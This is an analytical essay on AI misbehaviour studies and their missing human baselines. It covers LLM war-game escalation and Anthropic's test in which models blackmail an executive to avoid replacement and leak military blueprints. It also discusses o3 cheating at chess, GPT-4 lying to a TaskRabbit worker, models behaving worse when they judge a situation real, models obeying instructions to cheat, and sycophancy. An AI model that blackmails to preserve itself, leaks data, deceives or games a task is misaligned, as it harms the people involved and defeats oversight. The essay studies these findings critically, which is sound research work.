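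GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played by simulating whole teams, including their discussions. The table shows how many of the 21 possible actions each model chose at a rate not significantly different from the experts', and how often teams chose aggressively in the second move.

| | Actions matching the experts | Aggressive after an aggressive first move | Aggressive after a de-escalatory first move |
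|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 100% | 86% |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the experts on about half of the actions. A match doesn't rule out a small difference, because there were only 48 teams. If half the teams choose an action, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 64%.

The last column is the closest the study comes to measuring restraint. Expert teams that began by de-escalating were less likely than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o to turn aggressive later, but GPT-4's figure is well within the experts' margin of error (50% to 78%).

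All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation.

The results depended on the prompt as well as the model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive without a simulated discussion than with one, and their choices were further from the experts'. GPT-4o became more aggressive than the experts as the discussions grew longer. The simulated players hardly ever disagreed, and describing them all as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. Payne's summary, that the study found models significantly more aggressive than experts, is too simple.

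The study by Lamparth and colleagues can't fill the gap in Payne's study because the options it describes go up to conventional strikes and an invasion but don't include nuclear weapons, and the models it tested are now several generations old. Its design is still worth repeating with current models because it compares them with relevant experts rather than with a historical record.

### What Payne's results support without human players

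In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that war games between models provide data on models, not people. (Reddie is also one of the SIGNAL researchers.) This is a good objection to using models as substitutes for human players. It applies less to the headlines, which were about models, although a claim that models are *less* restrained than people needs data on both.

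Panda and Reddie think the escalation is unsurprising. Books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with little on how to back down or accept defeat, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public because deterrence depends on it. A model trained on such texts would learn to escalate. This is plausible, but they don't test it, and it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 was so restrained in some games.

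Nine of Payne's games had no deadline within the scenario, and twelve had one after 12 to 20 turns. These are the average values of the models' actions on the ladder.

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 |

Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It reached the tactical level in one of the four games without a deadline and in all eight with one. If the nine games that reached that level had been distributed at random among the twelve, a split this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time (4 in 220). So even without a human baseline, we can conclude that GPT-5.2 almost certainly behaved differently in the two sets of games.

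It is less clear whether the deadlines caused the difference. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios, and the games with deadlines included the scenarios with an imminent nuclear attack and a threat of annihilation. Running the same scenarios with and without a deadline would settle this. Payne also suspects that training on human raters' preferences made GPT-5.2 cautious, but says this can't be proved from outside OpenAI.

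His other caveats are sensible. He writes that 21 games can't establish robust statistical confidence for every finding, that seven scenarios are a small sample of possible crises, and that newer models might behave differently. Newer models have since replaced all three models he tested, and one of those, Claude Sonnet 4, came out in May 2025, nine months before the paper.

Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that militaries already use models to support decisions. The deadline result still suggests that anyone testing a model for that purpose should vary the time pressure, because a model that seems cautious in one scenario may not be in another.

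People might change their behavior just as much near the end of a game. SIGNAL's players also used nuclear weapons in the final round, when nobody could retaliate, and GPT-5.2's justification for one late strike was that there was "no future turn to recover". Researchers could compare people with the models by having people play Payne's game. At ten minutes a turn, the whole tournament would take two players about 55 hours each, or 110 hours in total. That is less than a twentieth of the human work in METR's original study of long tasks, although senior officials would be harder to recruit than programmers.

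## Blackmail, cheating and flattery: misconduct with and without a human comparison

Payne's war games had no human players, and neither did a widely reported test of whether AI systems would blackmail someone at work. Like the war games, the blackmail test measured propensity. Researchers have good data on how often people cheat and debatable data on how often they flatter, but apparently none on how often they blackmail.

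### An AI agent with a secret to use

In June 2025 Anthropic published results for 16 language models, each playing "Alex", an AI agent at a fictional company. Alex reads all the company's email and can send messages without approval. It learns from the emails that the company will replace it later that day and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair, but nobody tells it to blackmail anyone. In the main version, Alex also has instructions to serve American interests, while the company is moving towards a more global outlook.

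In a second scenario, a company that claims to share Alex's goal asks for secret military blueprints, and nobody threatens to replace Alex. Anthropic ran each model 100 times on each version. These are some of the results.

| Model | Blackmail: threat and conflicting goal | Blackmail: threat only | Leaking blueprints: conflicting goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
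| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

The rates depended heavily on details of the prompt. Claude Opus 4 leaked the blueprints in 84% of runs when its goal was to promote individual autonomy, and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. Telling it not to use people's private affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

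Anthropic wrote the scenario to make blackmail likely. Its researchers kept adjusting the prompts until Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehaved more often. They also closed off the alternatives, for example by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody could reach the board in time. The 96% therefore shows that there is a situation in which Claude Opus 4 usually resorts to blackmail, but not how often it would do so in ordinary work, and Anthropic knew of no real case. The selection also puts Claude at a disadvantage in the table, because nobody searched as hard for a scenario that would make GPT-4o misbehave.

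No study seems to have put people in Alex's position. Anthropic remarks that human insider threats are rare, which is presumably true, but few employees discover a manager's affair just as he is about to dismiss them. The rate among all employees is weak evidence of the rate among the few in that position, just as the record since 1945 is weak evidence of what leaders would do in Payne's scenarios.

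A human version would be easy to run, at least as a role-play, because the models received the whole scenario as text. Researchers could give people the same text and ask them to decide what Alex does. This would test a possible explanation raised by Anthropic, that the emails about the affair may work like the gun in a Chekhov play, which the audience expects someone to fire before the end. If 60% of people also sent the threat because the story seemed to call for it, the story would largely explain the models' high rates. If only 2% did, that explanation would look weak. Neither result would show what people do to a real boss, since role-players don't face real consequences such as prison.

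Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it thought the situation was real. In another version of the test, Anthropic asked it to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It concluded that it was real in 107 of 500 runs, and blackmailed Kyle in 55% of those. It concluded that it was in a test in 324 runs, and blackmailed him in 6.5% of those. Anthropic suggests that its test may underestimate how often models would misbehave in real life. That is possible, but Anthropic didn't assign these beliefs at random, so whatever led the model to treat the emails as real in some runs might also have led it to take the threat more seriously. Anthropic also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what actually drives its behavior.

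The newest of these models is now more than a year old, and several later ones do much better. In a 2026 rerun of the scenario, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never blackmailed anyone, even when told that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 still did so in 94% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 95%. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have improved on this scenario, but it has been public since 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also scored 0%, wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. A model that recognizes this scenario might still act badly in one it doesn't recognize.

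### Chimpanzees and null hypotheses

Much of the criticism of such tests concerns what their results should be compared with. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) likens research on AI "scheming" to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that developers don't want. The chimpanzee Washoe once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and people took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. But her trainers hadn't worked out how often an ape that signs all day would produce a fitting pair by chance. Enthusiasm for the research collapsed after Herbert Terrace, who ran the project with Nim Chimpsky, went through the recordings and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it.

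Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, find similar anecdotes in AI research. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) and falsely told the worker it was blind. People who retell the story usually leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

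Summerfield and colleagues' main statistical complaint is that many studies show only that models sometimes fall short of ideal conduct. They argue that "perfect behaviour is not an adequate null hypothesis", a null hypothesis being what researchers would expect to see if nothing interesting were going on. Prompts have quirks and models choose words partly at random, so some bad outputs will appear without any bad intent. Their example is a study of cheating at chess, in which OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games. They accept that this was cheating, but the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, and such moves might simply be bad ones.

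The argument from randomness has little force against the highest blackmail rates, because Anthropic ran a control. When it removed both the threat and the conflicting goal, no model blackmailed Kyle, and Llama 4 Maverick leaked information in just one run of the other scenario. If random variation produced blackmail even 3% of the time, a model would have only about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without any (0.97¹⁰⁰), so random variation can't account for 96 cases in 100. Anthropic also ran a control for a third, more far-fetched scenario, in which Alex could let Kyle die by cancelling an emergency alert. It excluded every model that cancelled the alert in more than 1% of runs without a motive, since those models had probably misunderstood the task.

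Summerfield and colleagues have a better case when they ask for a control that changes the cover story but keeps the conflict. They imagine a model that is told to recommend one dessert, then reads that another is better and wavers between them. If models depart from instructions as often over desserts as over their own shutdown, a study of "shutdown resistance" has mostly measured how models handle contradictory instructions. Anthropic's control removed the contradiction, so it doesn't rule out this explanation.

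They also suspect that what researchers call scheming is often just the model doing what the prompt asks. Anthropic's results for GPT-4.1 fit this suspicion well: it blackmailed Kyle in 80% of runs when it had a goal to protect and in none when it didn't. The results for Claude Opus 4 don't fit, because it blackmailed him in 86% of runs without any assigned goal, and in 37% after an explicit instruction not to. The two models score similarly in the main version, but probably for different reasons.

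A human comparison group would provide another null hypothesis, that a model misbehaves about as often as people who read the same text. Summerfield and colleagues don't ask for such a group, although they compare a role-playing model to an actor who plays a gangster on stage without being one. That comparison could also be tested on people, since they can play roles too.

### Paying people to cheat for someone else

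For cheating, there is a human comparison group. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test of honesty in which people see ten rolls of a die and report them, earning one cent for each point they report. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. When people reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. The rolls appeared on a computer screen, which tends to make people more honest than rolling a die in private.

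The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions for someone else who would report the rolls for them. Some asked for honest reports, and others wrote things like "please cheat for the maximum". GPT-4 and another 975 people carried out the instructions.

Köbis and colleagues paid these human agents to follow instructions. Each agent handled four sets of instructions, and one set, chosen at random, earned a bonus of five cents for every report that matched what the writer had wanted. If an agent was told to report ten sixes but only two of the ten rolls were sixes, reporting honestly would earn 10 cents instead of 50. Since there was a one-in-four chance that this set would count, refusing cost 10 cents on average.

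The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that people complied with 42% of instructions to cheat fully, and GPT-4 with 93%. About half of the human agents refused and gave honest reports. In a later run with four models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of such instructions, and Meta's Llama 3.3 with 79%. GPT-4's figure probably rose because this run used only instructions written for machines, and because the researchers took the median of four attempts at each instruction, which hides an occasional refusal.

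The wording of the instructions can't explain the difference in compliance between people and the machine. People might have written more bluntly to the machine than to a person, which would have made the machine's instructions easier to obey. To test this, Köbis and colleagues also gave people the instructions meant for a machine and gave the machine those meant for people, without telling either about the swap. The machine still complied, and many people still refused.

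This is a proper human baseline for a propensity claim, because the people and the models received the same requests and the same dice. It supports the conclusion that these models were much readier than people to carry out an openly dishonest request. It is less clear how far that extends to real work, because the people who refused gave up only ten cents. A junior clerk who refuses to falsify a report may lose a job, and so would probably comply more than 42% of the time.

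The human rate also depends on who does the cheating and how. Only 5% of people cheated when they reported for themselves. When they delegated to a simple program by writing a rule for each number, about 25% asked for dishonest reports. That rose to about 50% when they chose example data to train the program, and to about 85% when they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A writer could cite any of these as "the human rate of cheating at dice". A model that carries out another person's request should be compared with a person who does the same, and the 42% comes from people in that role.

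Köbis and colleagues also tested three reminders on the models: that dishonesty violates principles of fairness, that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and that misreporting is prohibited. They placed each reminder in the system prompt, where a company puts its standing instructions, or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the six combinations. The other three models mostly went on cheating unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's message, and a user who wants to cheat has no reason to put it there. The human agents never received these reminders, so it is unknown whether they would have responded better.

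### Taxes for the Red Cross

The researchers repeated the experiment with taxes. People earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross. Another 869 people acted as agents, again with a bonus for doing what the instructions intended. Köbis and colleagues give the full breakdown for instructions to declare nothing.

| | Declared all income | Declared part of it | Declared nothing |
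|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Machine | 35% | 4% | 61% |

People and the machine each took money from the Red Cross 65% of the time and were completely honest the rest of the time. But most of the people who cheated hid only part of the income, so people complied fully 26% of the time and the machine 61%. If the partial cheats hid half of the income on average, people hid about 46% of it in total and the machine 63%. The machine still cheated more, but the gap is much smaller than the usual summary, which compares 26% with 61%, suggests.

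Some of the people who declared part of the income may have been confused rather than half-hearted. When the instructions asked for honesty, 10% of people still declared only part, compared with 4% for the machine. Confusion on that scale could explain some of the 39%, but not most of it.

Both experiments support the claim that machines are more willing than people to carry out a fully dishonest order, but only the dice experiment supports the claim that they are more willing to cheat at all. Without human participants for comparison, the machine's 35% honesty rate in the tax study would have looked disgraceful.

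All four models are now old, and their rates shouldn't be quoted as facts about AI in general. The human rates will stay useful longer, because anyone can give the same instructions to a new model and compare the result with what these people did.

### Flattery and the verdict of strangers

Developers call it sycophancy when a model flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on three collections of personal problems and reported that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The three collections have very different human baselines.

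| Collection | Human endorsement | Average model endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | About 87% |
| 2,000 personal conflicts from Reddit | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts | Not measured | 47% |

The paper says the models' rate on requests for advice was 48% higher than people's, but it labels the 48 as the difference from a human baseline of 39%. That puts the models at about 87%, more than twice the human rate. The headline figure of 49% appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, it combines a measured gap (48), a gap that follows from how the posts were chosen (51) and a figure that isn't based on any human answers (47).

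The conflicts came from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint with the same title that they treated the top comment as the verdict and kept only posts where the top commenter judged the poster to be in the wrong. This guaranteed a human rate of 0%, much as the ARC panel's 100% was guaranteed. Individual readers of the forum surely disagree with the top comment sometimes. If one in four disagreed with each verdict, the average reader would endorse 25% of these posters.

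A model that answered by coin flip would endorse 50% of these posts, so the 51% alone doesn't prove flattery. To separate flattery from bad judgment, researchers would also need the models' verdicts on posts where the forum sided with the author. Approval of 51% of those posts would suggest that the models couldn't tell who was right, while approval of 99% would suggest that they could but were too lenient. The models also had to answer with only a verdict, which isn't how a chatbot usually talks to someone in distress. Cheng and colleagues write that their result also holds against the judgments of online workers, which addresses the worry about relying on a single top comment but not the lack of posts where the forum sided with the author.

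The requests for advice provide better evidence of flattery, because the human rate there could have taken any value. However, the main analysis kept only the answers that GPT-4o classified as clearly approving or disapproving of what the user had done, which were 885 of 3,027 for the typical model. When the researchers included the vaguer answers, models still endorsed users far more than people did, according to the preprint.

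### Friends and advisers

The human answers to the requests for advice came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional columnists. These writers don't know the person asking and will never have to face them. They also write for an audience, and readers may well vote for a sharp reply over a tactful one. A friend has heard about the quarrel before, perhaps knows the other person, and wants to stay friends. Friends might therefore endorse a user's conduct much more than 39% of the time.

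Testing whether chatbots are more flattering than the people someone would otherwise ask requires those people's answers, which Cheng and colleagues didn't collect. Researchers could ask volunteers to send the same account of a conflict to a friend and to a chatbot, then have raters judge both replies without knowing which was which. A chatbot sold as a counsellor should be compared with counsellors. The columnists are the closest match to counsellors, but the published average combines their answers with the Reddit comments.

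Strangers have no reason to be kind, which is one advantage of using them as a baseline. A crowd of them may judge more accurately than a friend whether the user behaved well. However, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum reflects the norms of a particular population, and their participants were all in the US.

The researchers also ran three experiments on the effects of flattery, with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version of the chatbot treated their actions as justified, and the other treated them as unjustified. Participants who got the flattering version rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. In another experiment, participants read the same replies labeled as coming from either a person or an AI. The label made no clear difference to these judgments,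 although participants trusted the supposed person more.

So a flattering friend would probably do about as much harm per conversation as a flattering chatbot. Whether chatbots make matters worse depends on how often friends flatter, and that rate is missing. The experiments also compared flattery with disapproval rather than with a neutral reply, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from people softening their stance after criticism, rather than hardening it after praise.

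### Millions of conversations, identical copies and no prison

One could object that human rates are irrelevant because a single model talks to millions of people, its copies share the same faults, and it can't go to prison. Each of these differences matters, but they have different consequences.

Köbis and colleagues argue that cheating would increase if machines made delegation more common, even if people asked machines to cheat no more often than they ask each other and machines refused just as often. Their die-roll rates, combined with invented numbers of requests, can illustrate this.

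| | Requests to cheat fully | Share carried out | Number carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 1,000 | 42% | 420 |
| GPT-4 does the same work | 1,000 | 93% | 930 |
| Twice as many requests, to machines that refuse as often as people | 2,000 | 42% | 840 |

The third row shows that a machine can match the human rate and still double the harm, because it operates at a larger scale. The human rate is therefore not enough on its own. But we need the first row to know that the harm has doubled, since measuring what changes when machines take over requires knowing what people did before.

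The argument about copies is that their failures can cluster. Suppose 1,000 employees each have an independent 1% chance of leaking a secret each year. About ten will leak, and hardly ever more than 20. Suppose instead that 1,000 copies of a model all leak if a certain kind of email arrives, which has a 1% chance of happening each year. The average is again ten leaks a year, but in about 99 years out of 100 there are none, and in the remaining year all 1,000 copies leak. Comparing only the averages would make the model look as safe as the staff.

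Copies of a model don't always act alike. Given the same emails, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs, but Claude Opus 3 did so in 51. People's failures can also cluster, as when a manager tells a whole department to falsify its figures. Shared faults have an advantage too. Nobody can retrain a whole workforce overnight, but a developer that finds a fault in a model can correct it in every copy, as Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have done for this scenario.

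The point about punishment matters most for designing a baseline. People who don't blackmail their managers may be decent, or they may be afraid of the police. An employer choosing between a person and a model should count that fear in the person's favor, and compare people under the law with models under whatever monitoring the company has. A test of whether models have fewer scruples than people should remove the fear of punishment on both sides. The die-roll experiment comes close to this, because the human agents faced no penalty for cheating and received extra money for it. About half still refused to cheat, so fear of punishment is unlikely to explain their honesty, although they may have cared what the researchers would think.

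### When a fixed limit is enough

These replies do support holding machines to a fixed limit on blackmail, like the limit on drug doses in a hospital's software. A company can reasonably require perfect conduct even if perfect conduct is a poor null hypothesis for deciding what a result is evidence of.

Some of the dispute about Anthropic's test comes from confusing how likely a model is to misbehave with what precautions to take. Summerfield and colleagues consider the objection that AI scheming could be so dangerous that researchers should accept any evidence of it. They answer that judging evidence by how alarming it would be, if true, leads to groupthink. They are right about the evidence, but that doesn't settle which precautions to take. A company can believe there is only a 2% chance that a model would blackmail anyone and still deny it access to email.

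Several conclusions from the blackmail test don't depend on how often people would choose blackmail in the same situation. Claude Opus 4 could choose blackmail without being told to, a direct instruction didn't reliably stop it, and the newest Claude and GPT models do better on the same scenario. Two findings from the other studies also need no human comparison. A reminder in the system prompt rarely stopped three of the four models from cheating at dice, and a flattering chatbot leaves people less inclined to apologize than a disapproving one does.

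A human rate is needed to support claims that a model has fewer scruples than an employee, that it flatters more than a friend, or that cheating will rise if it takes over a person's job. It is also needed to support the excuse that people would have done the same, which nobody has checked for the blackmail scenario.

A fixed limit works less well for flattery. An AI should never blackmail anyone and should always report a 3 as a 3, but a chatbot that never endorsed anything its users did would be useless, because many of them are in the right. Setting a limit therefore requires deciding which users are in the right. In personal quarrels there is seldom a better authority on this than other people's judgment, so a human comparison is again needed, this time to determine the correct answers.

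For rare and serious misconduct, however, a fixed limit may be the only standard anyone can check. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* runs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3/*n*. A clean record over 100 runs is compatible with a rate of 3%, which would mean 30,000 cases if a million agents each faced such a choice once. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, in scenarios the model doesn't recognize as tests. That is feasible with a model, but no ethics board would approve a study that gave 30,000 people a secret about their boss and waited to see who used it.
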